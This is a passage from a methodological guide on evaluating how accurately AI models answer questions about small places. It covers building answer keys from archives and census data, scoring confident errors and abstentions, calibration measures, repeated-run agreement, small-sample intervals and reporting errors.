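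For a local test, this suggests giving the experts the work that requires knowing the place. They decide the correct answers to the short questions and mark every claim on a model's page that isn't covered by the answer key. The automated judge compares replies to the short questions with the key, and a person rechecks a random sample along with every reply about a high-consequence fact. Once the experts have marked the 30 claims about Orrin Falls, the evaluator can add them to the key with their dates. The judge can then mark those claims when another model's page repeats them, and the experts need to check only new claims.

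## Building an answer key from sparse archives and official statistics

If the answer key has the wrong date, an automated judge will mark correct answers wrong. An evaluator can take most answers about a city like Haldane from published sources, but some answers about Orrin Falls exist only on paper, and others come from official statistics that are much less precise than they look.

### What each kind of record can prove

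Paper records settle questions that web sources can't. They also help expose guesses, because they probably weren't in the models' training data. If the only evidence of when a footbridge opened is in the clerk's vault, a precise date from a model is almost certainly a guess.

| Record | What it can prove | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Council or school board minutes | What the body decided, when, and who held office | A vote to do something doesn't prove that anyone did it |
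| Deeds | Who owned a property and when it changed hands | They usually omit tenants, and owners may have lived elsewhere |
| Directories | Which people and businesses were at an address in about a given year | Publishers collected entries months earlier and left some people out |
| Gazetteers | A place's name, county and status at a given date | Compilers often copied earlier editions |
| Local newspapers | That an event happened, and roughly when | Reporters misspelled names, and some announced events never took place |
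| Library clipping files | Where to find the original report | Clippings often lack the newspaper's name or date |
| Cemetery and parish registers | The date of a burial, baptism or marriage | Ages and birthplaces came from relatives, who may have guessed |
| Oral histories | How people used a place, and events that nobody wrote down | Exact dates are often wrong |

A document can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. A burial register is an excellent source for the date of a burial but a poor one for the dead person's age. The evaluator should therefore grade each source for the particular claim:

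- **A:** a record that the responsible body made at the time, such as the minutes of a vote.
- **B:** an account from the time by someone else who was in a position to know, such as a newspaper report of the vote.
- **C:** a first-hand memory, or a later history that names its sources.
- **D:** a later account that names no sources, as many web pages about village history do.

A reasonable rule is to accept an answer that has one grade A source, or two independent sources of grade B or C. Researchers can use grade D sources to decide where to look, but shouldn't use them to confirm an answer.

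### Turning records into answers

For each question, the evaluator can work through the same steps:

1. Note the record's title, date, page and custodian, and photograph the page if the custodian allows it.
2. Grade the source for this claim.
3. Look for a second source that doesn't depend on the first, even if the first is grade A, because clerks make mistakes too.
4. State the period for which the answer is true.
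5. Give the question a status: answered, disputed, never happened, or no record found.

Suppose the village's anniversary book says that the Orrin Falls school closed in 1974. The school board's minutes, held at the district office, record a vote in March 1976 to close it that June, and a newspaper from June 1976 describes the last day of classes. The answer is 1976, supported by a grade A source and a grade B source. The book is grade D for this claim because it gives no source for the date.

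The fourth step matters most for questions about people in office. *ChroniclingAmericaQA*, a set of 487,000 questions that Piryani, Mozafari and Jatowt (2024) generated from American newspapers of 1800 to 1920, includes "Who was sheriff of the county of Hanover?" The reference answer, Jesse Winn, comes from a Virginia newspaper of August 1830. A model given the newspaper passage can answer the question, but without the passage the question has many right answers. A local test should ask who was sheriff of Hanover County in August 1830.

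### When there is no record

A failed search doesn't prove that something never happened. How much it proves depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that Orrin Falls once had a bank, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would have found a trace of the bank if there had been one. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the bank existed is

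$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5. If the evaluator has read a complete run of business directories, $d$ might be 0.9, and the probability falls to 9%. If only a few scattered newspapers survive, $d$ might be 0.3, and the probability is still 41%. The first search, with a local expert's agreement, could support the status "never happened", while the second supports only "no record found".

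Some questions have no answer that anyone can check. Suppose a fire in 1931 destroyed the village's early minutes, and no other source names its first mayor. The right response is to abstain, or to say that no record seems to survive. If a model names a mayor, the evaluator can't show that the name is false, so the answer key should class it as an unsupported claim, not a confident error. In the railway museum question, by contrast, any closing date is false because local records and residents establish that there was no museum.

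LocalBench has no unanswerable questions. Gao and colleagues told the model that wrote its Reddit and news questions to skip any whose answer was "not clearly stated or verifiable". As a result, abstaining is never the best response. The test of 40 places could include one unanswerable question per place and report the results separately from the gap $G$. The evaluator should record which archives they searched and when, since someone may later find the missing minutes.

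### Errors in scanned newspapers

Searchable old newspapers usually depend on optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image of a page into text. *American Stories* (2023), a project to extract text from some 20 million newspaper scans in the Library of Congress's free Chronicling America collection, measured how often OCR programs misread characters. Tesseract, a free program, got 10.6% of characters wrong on 64 randomly chosen lines and 17.0% on a second set with more of the older, harder pages.

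"Orrin Falls" has ten letters. If the software had an independent 10.6% chance of misreading each letter, it would get the whole name right only about a third of the time ($0.894^{10} \approx 0.33$). Errors tend to cluster on bad pages, so an exact search would probably find more than a third of the mentions, but it could still miss many.

Garbled words are easy to notice, but *A Machine Learning Approach to Quantitative Prosopography* (2018), which used newspapers from the same collection, also lists errors that produce a different, correctly spelled word. If the software turns "Hill Street" into "Mill Street", nothing in the text looks wrong. It can also split a word in two or fail to rejoin one that the printer hyphenated at the end of a line. The evaluator should therefore search for several spellings, browse the likely dates by hand, and check every answer against the page image.

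Piryani and colleagues tested how much OCR errors affect question answering. They corrected the scanned text with GPT-3.5, generated questions from the corrected version, and gave models one version or the other. Llama 2 70B included the reference answer in 48.4% of its replies with the corrected text and 6.4% with the raw text. A smaller model trained on the questions gave exact matches 63.9% of the time with the corrected text and 40.4% with the raw text. These are old models, and current ones probably handle noisy text better. Part of the drop also comes from the scoring, because the reference answers use the corrected spellings and a model that copied a garbled name would be marked wrong.

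The question set is a useful test of reading but a risky model for an answer key. GPT-3.5 couldn't correct about a fifth of the paragraphs, and the team discarded them, so the set leaves out many of the worst scans. Six graduate students rated 360 of the questions and answers for readability, relevance and clarity, but not for whether the answers matched the printed page. Automatic processing also introduced mistakes. For a question about the day a board of road commissioners held its semi-annual meetings, the newspaper's answer was Monday, but software that converts relative dates changed it to 20 October 1856.

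### Other faults in the record

Places change their names and boundaries. A village may have been called Orrin's Mill until the railway arrived, and if its county split in 1880, its older deeds may be in another county's courthouse. Old gazetteers and postal guides help date such changes. Without a list of former names, an evaluator can easily mistake a failed search for an absence of records. Labels added later can also be wrong. Among the examples in *ChroniclingAmericaQA*, the *Sierra County Advocate* appears under New Mexico in one row and Montana in another.

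Several sources may also repeat the same mistake. The anniversary book's date for the school might appear on a historical marker, in a newspaper column about the marker, and on three websites. Together these count as one grade D source. Shared wording, or an odd error in common such as a misspelled surname, is a good sign of copying. LocalBench was exposed to this problem because its question-writing instructions allowed answers that several Reddit commenters agreed on, and people on a local forum may all have heard the same rumour.

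Record keepers also left people out. Deeds seldom mention tenant farmers, and old newspapers often printed a married woman's name as "Mrs" followed by her husband's. In a segregated town, the paper may have ignored the Black school entirely. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that LocalBench's English-only sources leave out local knowledge shared in Spanish or Native languages. For these groups, failing to find a record is very weak evidence that something didn't exist or happen, and oral histories, with the speakers' consent, may be the best evidence available.

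AI-written pages can now look like local history, much as AI-written voter guides looked like research on the candidates. A page that gives precise dates for a tiny village but names no archive belongs in grade D. If the page cites a record, the evaluator should ask the record's custodian whether it exists.

### The margin of error in a small county

Official statistics seem to be an easier source of answers. Half of LocalBench's 34 indicators come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a U.S. Census Bureau survey of a sample of households. Each estimate therefore has a margin of error, which the Bureau reports at the 90% confidence level. The margins are wide for small counties because their samples are small.

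The table shows ACS estimates for 2019–2023 from the Maryland Department of Planning for Kent County, Maryland, which has 19,265 people. It covers five measures that LocalBench uses. LocalBench marks a numerical answer right only if it is within 2% of the published figure. The last column gives the approximate probability that the true value is within 2% of the estimate, assuming sampling errors are normally distributed.

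| Measure | Estimate | Margin of error | 2% of the estimate | Chance that the true value is within 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average household size | 2.07 | ±0.06 | 0.04 | 74% |
| Share of homes with owners living in them | 72.1% | ±3.5 points | 1.4 points | 50% |
| Average journey to work, in minutes | 27.0 | ±2.5 | 0.5 | 28% |
| People reporting "American" ancestry | 1,304 | ±304 | 26 | 11% |
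| People who speak a language other than English at home | 1,069 | ±251 | 21 | 11% |

If a model gave the true number of people in Kent County who spoke another language at home, the 2% rule would mark its answer wrong about nine times in ten.

The rule also rejects correct answers much more often for small counties than for large ones. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding and Using American Community Survey Data* (2019) gives homeownership rates of 71.4% ± 4.6 points for Martin County, Kentucky, which has about 12,000 people, and 61.9% ± 0.5 points for Jefferson County, which has more than 700,000. A model that gave the true rates would pass almost every time in Jefferson County but only about 39% of the time in Martin County. The marking rule alone could therefore make models look less accurate about rural places.

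Models repeat published figures rather than estimate true values, so the margin of error hardly matters to their answers. This supports the rule, but the published figures change with each release. The Maryland Department of Planning's tables give the number of widowed women in Kent County as 1,038 for 2015–2019 and 1,111 for 2019–2023. The difference is well within the margins of error, yet a model that reproduced the older figure exactly would fail the newer question.

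LocalBench asks about counties "in 2022" without specifying which U.S. Census Bureau release to use. The bureau publishes one-year estimates only for places with at least 65,000 people. In 2016, only 3 of the 1,321 counties outside metropolitan and smaller "micropolitan" areas had them. For a small county, the 2022 figure must therefore be a five-year average, which the bureau warns can't describe any single year.

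### Checking official figures before using them

Gao and colleagues exempted the statistical questions from their quality filter because they considered the figures already verified, but at least two of the indicators needed checking.

One indicator is the median year in which homeowners moved in. Two per cent of 2008 is 40 years, so under the stated rule a model could give any year from 1968 to 2048 and be marked correct. If the questions are spread evenly over the indicators, about 3% of the numerical questions ask for this year. That matters because several models scored only 6% or 7% on the numerical questions overall. Qwen3 30B scored 2.2%, so either it often failed to give a plausible year or the team handled these questions differently.

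The other is the number of "native" residents who moved to their current home before 2010. The Census table LocalBench cites doesn't appear to contain that figure. The closest line counts US citizens by birth who were born outside the 50 states and entered the country before 2010. In Kent County that is 159 people, whereas about 3,760 households had moved into their homes before 2010. If LocalBench used this line, it would mark a sensible answer wrong.

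Websites that repackage official data need the same caution. CensusDepth's *Loving County, Texas* gives the county's median household income as $163,571 and City-Stats' *Loving County, TX* gives it as $51,087, though both cite the ACS for 2023. The 2020 census counted 64 people there, according to the Permian Basin Regional Planning Commission's *Loving County*, while Data USA gives 117 for the same year. Percentages can also mislead in a county this small. USAFacts reports a poverty rate of 6.1% for 2020–2024, which represents two people.

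Even reputable figures can conflict. The Montana Department of Labor & Industry (2024) puts Petroleum County's 2023 population at 554. R for the Rest of Us' *Montana* (2026) gives 401, from the ACS for 2019–2023, and notes that it leaves out the margins of error. An evaluator who copied either number without its source could mark the other one wrong. Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a county is "persistently poor", have the same problem. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the list of such counties can change by roughly 60 to 100, depending on the surveys and rounding method the analyst uses.

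For population, a full census count is usually better than a survey estimate, though it isn't exact. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding Disclosure Avoidance-Related Variability in the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* explains that the Bureau deliberately alters small counts to protect privacy. In its trial data, this changed the totals for most places with fewer than 250 people by no more than three. Missed and double-counted people caused larger errors in the Bureau's simulations, shifting the totals for counties of 1,000 to 9,999 people by 121 on average.

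### A fairer rule for numerical answers

A fairer rule would take the margin of error into account and treat both places in a pair alike. For each matched question, the evaluator sets one tolerance:

$$t = \max\left(0.02,\ \frac{M_s}{A_s},\ \frac{M_l}{A_l}\right)$$

Here $A_s$ and $M_s$ are the published figure and its margin of error for the small place, and $A_l$ and $M_l$ are those for the large place. An answer is right if it is within a proportion $t$ of the published figure. If $t$ is more than 0.10, the evaluator drops the question for both places.

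For homeownership in Martin and Jefferson counties, $t$ is 4.6/71.4, or about 0.064. The key would accept answers from 66.8% to 76.0% for Martin County and from 57.9% to 65.9% for Jefferson County. For Kent County, the first three measures in the table could stay, but the questions on ancestry and language would be removed.

The limit of 0.10 is a judgement. *Margins of Error in the American Community Survey* (Burke, 2017) reviews several organisations' guidelines for the coefficient of variation, which is the standard error (the margin divided by 1.645) as a percentage of the estimate. The guidelines broadly agree that 15% or less is reliable. But a coefficient of 15% corresponds to a margin of about 25% of the estimate, which may be fine for describing a county but would mark far too many guesses correct in a test. The 0.10 limit corresponds to a coefficient of about 6%.

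Even this rule makes guessing easier than the 2% rule does, so the evaluator should check how often answering with the state average would pass in each group. The evaluator could instead name the release in the question and keep the 2% limit, since there is then only one published figure to recall. That is fair to the model, but few residents would ask about their county that way. Years need a separate rule, such as an exact match or a difference of at most one year.

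Choosing the right measures keeps many unreliable figures out of the answer key. Headwaters Economics (2022) judged the 2020 figures for people with limited English inaccurate in 80% of US counties, but the figures for median household income inaccurate in only 4%. Rural Data Central's *Data Reliability* describes an index that rates each county estimate by its coefficient of variation. The University of Kentucky (2020) points to Census table B98001, which shows how many households in a county the survey selected and how many its estimates include.

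Survey figures may be useless for villages. The Maryland Department of Planning's *Selected Social Characteristics* gives the population of Kennedyville as 456 ± 341 for 2018–2022, with no figure for median household income. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Increased Margins of Error in the 5-Year Estimates* explains that the 2016–2020 data failed the Bureau's own quality standard, but the Bureau published them anyway because no other source covers such small areas.

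### When the archive and the expert disagree

Archival documents are usually better than local experts for dates, votes and the spelling of names. But local experts know whether anyone carried out a decision, which building a document refers to, and what a name meant locally.

Residents can also tell an evaluator when a correct figure is misleading. In the Census Bureau's estimates for 2011–2015, two-thirds of the homes in Nantucket County, Massachusetts, were vacant, but more than 90% of those were for seasonal or occasional use. A model that cited the vacancy rate and described Nantucket as largely abandoned would be wrong. In Boone, North Carolina, a university town, the poverty rate was 64.8%, but it fell to 21.5% when students were excluded.

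When a document and an expert conflict, the evaluator should first check whether they refer to the same event. Suppose a former pupil says the Orrin Falls school closed in 1974, but the minutes give 1976. If the older classes moved to another town in 1974 and the rest left in 1976, each date is correct for a different event. The evaluator can then ask what year the last class left the building, which has only one correct answer.

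If the conflict remains, the next step is to check the original page, because the scan or transcript may contain a mistake. After that, the choice depends on who was in a position to know. For the date of a council vote, the minutes should count for more than someone's memory 50 years later. But if the minutes record a vote to pave Mill Road in 1962 and three people who lived on it remember gravel until the 1980s, the residents are the better source, because the minutes prove only that the council voted. An aerial photograph from those years might show whether the road was paved.

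When a conflict can't be resolved, the evaluator should record both accounts, mark the question as disputed and leave it out of the accuracy score, as when two experts disagree.

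## Scoring confident errors with small samples

Accuracy alone is a poor way to score the answers because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Suppose one model abstains when it is unsure and another always guesses. If each gets 100 of the 200 questions about small places right, both have an accuracy of 50%, even though the second model gave more wrong answers.

| | Abstaining model | Guessing model |
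|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Abstained | 80 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Answer rate | 60% | 100% |
| Error rate over all questions | 10% | 50% |
| Error rate among answers | 17% | 50% |

Let $c$ be the number of right answers, $p$ the number of partly right answers, $i$ the number of wrong answers and $a$ the number of abstentions. Then

$$\text{answer rate} = \frac{c+p+i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{error rate over all questions} = \frac{i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{error rate among answers} = \frac{i}{c+p+i}$$

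An evaluator needs the error rate over all questions and the error rate over the questions the model answered. A model that answered only 10 of 200 questions and got 5 wrong would have an error rate of 2.5% over all questions, but half of its answers would be false.

Real models differ in the same way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version of their hallucination paper. o4-mini answered more questions correctly, 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, but it also answered 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered only 20.8% incorrectly because it left 63.2% unanswered.

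They then told both models to always make their best guess. GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per 100 but got only about 6 more right, so it had missed few correct answers by abstaining. An evaluator can run the same check on a village test. If a model gets many of the extra questions right, it was abstaining too often.

### Choosing what a wrong answer costs

The AA-Omniscience index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the Net Score, combines right and wrong answers in one number:

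$$100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The abstaining model scores 40 and the guessing model scores 0. A model that abstained on every question would also score 0, and Jackson and colleagues note that it would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. It is therefore important to publish the answer rate beside the index.

The index takes one point off for a wrong answer, which may be too little for a question about a clinic or a polling place. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected score for answering is

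$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $q$ is greater than $t$, so answering raises the model's expected score exactly when the instruction permits it. The penalty is 1 at $t = 0.5$, 3 at $t = 0.75$ and 9 at $t = 0.9$. (The preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, and the Nature version corrects it.) With a penalty of 3, the abstaining model scores $100 - 3 \times 20 = 40$ points over the 200 questions, and the guessing model scores −200.

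The size of the penalty for wrong answers can greatly affect how models compare. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have given about 22 wrong answers per 100. It answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but scores 8 points lower. If each wrong answer deducted 3 points, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about 45 and Claude Fable 5.1 close to zero.

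In a local test, the penalty for a confident error can depend on the consequence rating each question already has, for example 1 for low, 3 for medium and 9 for high. These values are judgements, so the evaluator should set them before seeing any answers and publish the raw counts so that readers can apply their own.

Models only partly follow a stated confidence threshold. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. In nearly every case the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, although it had been told to answer only if it was more than 75% sure.

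Training can improve how models respond to a stated confidence threshold. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small Qwen3 model with varying thresholds. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy is still below the 90% implied by the higher threshold, and models trained with three other methods hardly changed their behaviour.

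Residents rarely tell an assistant how sure it has to be, so the main run should use ordinary questions and apply the penalties only in scoring. A separate run can state the penalty in the question to test whether the model can be more careful when asked.

### How certain an answer sounds

A wrong answer should count as a confident error if its wording contains no hedging, because the other ways of detecting confidence don't capture what a user would notice.

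Researchers measure hedging by "decisiveness", which *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) defines as the probability a reader would assign to a claim from its wording alone. The rater is usually a language model, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes prompting one with a few examples to extract each claim and rate how certain it sounds. Researchers then compare decisiveness with how consistently the tested model repeats its answer when asked again. A score of 1 means the two match, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so an unhedged answer is only weak evidence that the model would give the same answer twice.

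*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models hedge little because they favour a helpful, decisive tone, and Eikema and colleagues, who found that models use hedging words inconsistently.

A local test can use a simpler scale. Two people read each reply and mark the relevant claim as stated flatly, hedged or absent. They shouldn't see the answer key or otherwise know whether the claim is true, because a marker who knows it is false may look harder for a hedge. A general disclaimer at the bottom of a long reply doesn't count as a hedge on any particular claim.

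The markers should do this for right answers too. Suppose the abstaining model hedged 6 of its 20 wrong answers, leaving 14 confident errors, or 7 per 100 questions. If it also hedged 30 of its 100 right answers, it hedged right and wrong answers at the same 30% rate, so residents could not use its hedges to tell them apart.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An evaluator can also ask the model for the probability that its answer is correct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt that gives a model the question and its earlier answer, with instructions to choose one of ten labels from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). Asking after the model has answered keeps the request from changing the original answer.

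The Brier score measures how far these probabilities are from the results:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-y_j)^2$$

Here $s_j$ is the stated probability for answer $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each. Always guessing and stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, both with 0.103, and five models did worse than guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 although it was one of the newer models. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wasn't the best calibrated, but its two best scores are identical to three decimal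 places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't fully separate the two.

Some of the questions resemble those in a village test. One was about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. On questions like this, models tended to state 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, so they can recognise some facts they are unlikely to have learned. A model may be just as unlikely to have learned the year a village school closed, but that question resembles thousands of others with well-known answers, and without listed options there is no obvious figure to default to.

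Models that report the same confidence can also differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a short chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98% confidence, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but averaged only 89% confidence.

The largest recent overestimate comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra predicted that it would resolve 62% of 87 open problems and resolved 10%. The model had selected only problems that it gave at least a 50% chance of solving, and this kind of selection favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. It still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it later solved, so a model's probabilities can be far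 too high and still help an evaluator decide which answers to check first.

LocalBench's weak correlations between confidence and correctness suggest that even this may fail for local facts. With 200 answers, it is enough to sort them into three or four confidence bands and compare each band's stated confidence with its share of correct answers. This comparison should supplement the count of confident errors because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

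### Agreement across repeated runs

Checking for agreement assumes that a model that is guessing will give a different answer each time. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Their published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per 100 questions, while its right answers fell from 71 to 61. Wrong answers also fell by about two-thirds for GPT-5 and Grok 4, and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5.

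Most of the remaining wrong answers were ones the model gave twice. A model that has learned something false will repeat it as steadily as a true fact, so more runs won't expose the error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these self-consistent errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted them by drawing 15 extra answers to each question a model got wrong. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent errors. If newer models follow the same pattern, checking whether answers agree will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

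Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, which groups replies by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

$$H = -\sum_k f_k \log f_k$$

Here $f_k$ is the share of replies with meaning $k$, and $H$ is zero when all the replies agree. They measured how often a method rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, where chance is 50%. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 88% on inconsistent errors and 46% on self-consistent ones. The low score on self-consistent errors follows almost by definition, since the team had selected errors on which all the replies agreed. A more informative result is that asking the model whether its own answer was true also worked less well on these errors, scoring 63% compared with 76% on inconsistent ones.

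Later studies found similar results. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy reached only 58% on questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to repeat confidently. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of hard science questions even when more than 80% of its replies agreed. Those questions were multiple choice, and some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain answer positions.

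*MortarBench* (2026), a test on mortgage applications, gave models two versions of each problem. Models were between 3 and 10.7 times as likely to get one version wrong when they got the other wrong as when they got the other right. This doesn't show that most errors come from stable false beliefs, as the paper concludes, because a model that guessed at random on the hard problems would also often get both versions wrong. A local test should therefore record whether a model gives the same wrong answer each time or different ones.

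Agreement between repeated answers will probably be most useful for dates and least useful where a model fills a gap in its knowledge with the usual pattern. A model asked ten times who answers emergency calls in Orrin Falls may name a fire department called after the village every time, even if that answer is wrong.

A second model can help catch errors that one model repeats across samples. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Two models are more likely to share a mistake if they learned it from the same web page, so agreement between them can't replace the answer key.

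### Intervals for small samples

If a model gets 4 of 20 questions right, its accuracy on all similar questions could be far from 20%. The usual margin of error, $1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives a range of 2% to 38%. It relies on an approximation that needs large samples, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it usually makes error bars much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions. The Wilson interval is a better choice:

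$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of questions and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 4 out of 20, the Wilson interval is about 8% to 42%. It differs most from the usual formula when the observed share is close to 0% or 100%. If a model makes no errors on ten questions about Orrin Falls, the usual formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 28%.

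### Questions about the same place

Both formulas assume that each answer is independent of the others, and answers about one village are not. A model that has seen little text about Orrin Falls, or that confuses it with another place, is likely to get several of its ten questions wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same place is $\rho$ and each place has $m$ questions, the number of independent answers that would carry the same information is

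$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.15, the 400 answers in the test of 40 places with ten questions each carry as much information as $400/2.35 \approx 170$ independent answers. At an error rate of 30%, the margin of error grows from about 4.5 to about 7 percentage points. For the 20 small places alone, it is about 10 points.

The value of 0.15 is an assumption, and the evaluator should estimate the correlation from the results. It would mean that true error rates differ between places by a standard deviation of about 18 points. With the same correlation and error rate, 400 questions are worth more when they cover more places:

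| Design | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 places, 5 questions each | 250 | 5.7 points |
| 40 places, 10 questions each | 170 | 6.9 points |
| 20 places, 20 questions each | 104 | 8.8 points |
| 10 places, 40 questions each | 58 | 11.8 points |

More places also mean more clerks to consult and more archives to search, so 40 may still be the sensible choice.

Many published tests ignore this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, and *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates these errors from a table with one row per question. Before using such a tool,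 the evaluator should average each question's three runs so that the tool doesn't count them as separate facts.

### What matched pairs add

The analysis should make use of the 20 matched pairs. If $d_i$ is the difference in accuracy within pair $i$, the standard error of the average gap $G$ is

$$SE(G) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{20}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20}(d_i-G)^2}{19}}$$

Suppose accuracy averages 70% for the large places and 50% for the small ones, with a standard deviation of 22 points between places in each group. If the evaluator ignored the pairs, the 95% interval for the 20-point gap would run from about 6 to 34 points. If scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, because places in the same part of the state with the same form of government tend to be similarly difficult, accounting for the pairs narrows the interval to about 10 to 30 points. That is roughly the interval that twice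 as many unpaired places would give.

Pairing may help less than this in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also reports that paired analysis can be several times more powerful when two models answer identical questions. The questions about Orrin Falls and Haldane share only their wording and concern different facts. If the scores of paired places are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't narrow the interval, though it still keeps the comparison fair.

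Even with a correlation of 0.5, a test with 20 pairs would reliably detect only a large gap. It would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 14 points, but detecting a 5-point gap equally often would take about 150 pairs. A result that isn't statistically significant would therefore not show that models answer questions about villages as accurately as questions about cities.

### Estimates for single villages

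Ten questions are too few to estimate a model's error rate for one village precisely, and comparing many villages makes the problem worse. If a model's true error rate were 40% for each of 20 villages, it would typically, by chance alone, get about one question wrong for the village with the fewest errors and seven for the village with the most.

Partial pooling reduces these exaggerated differences by moving each village's result towards the group average. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) recommends it for small groups of patients, and *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar method to AI tests. In its simplest form, the estimate for village $i$ is

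$$\hat\theta_i = w\,e_i + (1-w)\,\bar e, \qquad w=\frac{m\rho}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $e_i$ is the village's own error rate and $\bar e$ is the average for small places. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.15, $w$ is about 0.64. If the average is 40%, a village with six errors out of ten gets an estimate of about 53% instead of 60%, and a village with no errors gets about 14% instead of zero.

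The evaluator should pool villages only with other villages, because moving their scores towards an average that includes cities would hide the gap the test is meant to measure. For the same reason, the evaluator should calculate $G$ from the original scores. Pooling can also give a misleading score for a village that really is unusual, such as one with a famous battlefield and hundreds of web pages.

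Pooled estimates are steadier but still imprecise, with a margin of about 22 points either way in this example. That is too imprecise to rank villages, and publishing a ranking would invite residents to argue over differences that may be due to chance. The test can still be used to estimate the gap between small and large places in the state, reported with its uncertainty interval.

It also produces a list of verified errors, whose validity doesn't depend on sample size. If a model answers that the Orrin Falls clinic opens on Saturdays and the notice on the door shows that it doesn't, that one answer is enough to establish the error. The list should record how many of the three runs contained each error and whether the wording included a hedge.

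## Reporting errors, checking repairs and keeping the test usable

A list of verified errors helps residents only if it reaches someone who can correct the errors, such as the company behind the assistant, the owner of a website the assistant relied on, or a public office whose page is out of date.

### What an error report should contain

A company needs to be able to reproduce the error, judge how urgent it is and check the correction. The table shows a report on the invented Orrin Falls clinic. The evaluator can copy most of the report from the test's records.

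| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | The exact wording, including the county and state: is the clinic open on Saturdays? |
| Full answer | The whole reply with its links, and the false sentence marked |
| Product and version | The consumer app, a free account, and the model name on the screen |
| Date | 14 November 2026, 10:40 |
| Settings | Search on and used; location set to Orrin Falls; new conversation |
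| Frequency | The same error in three runs out of three, with no hedge |
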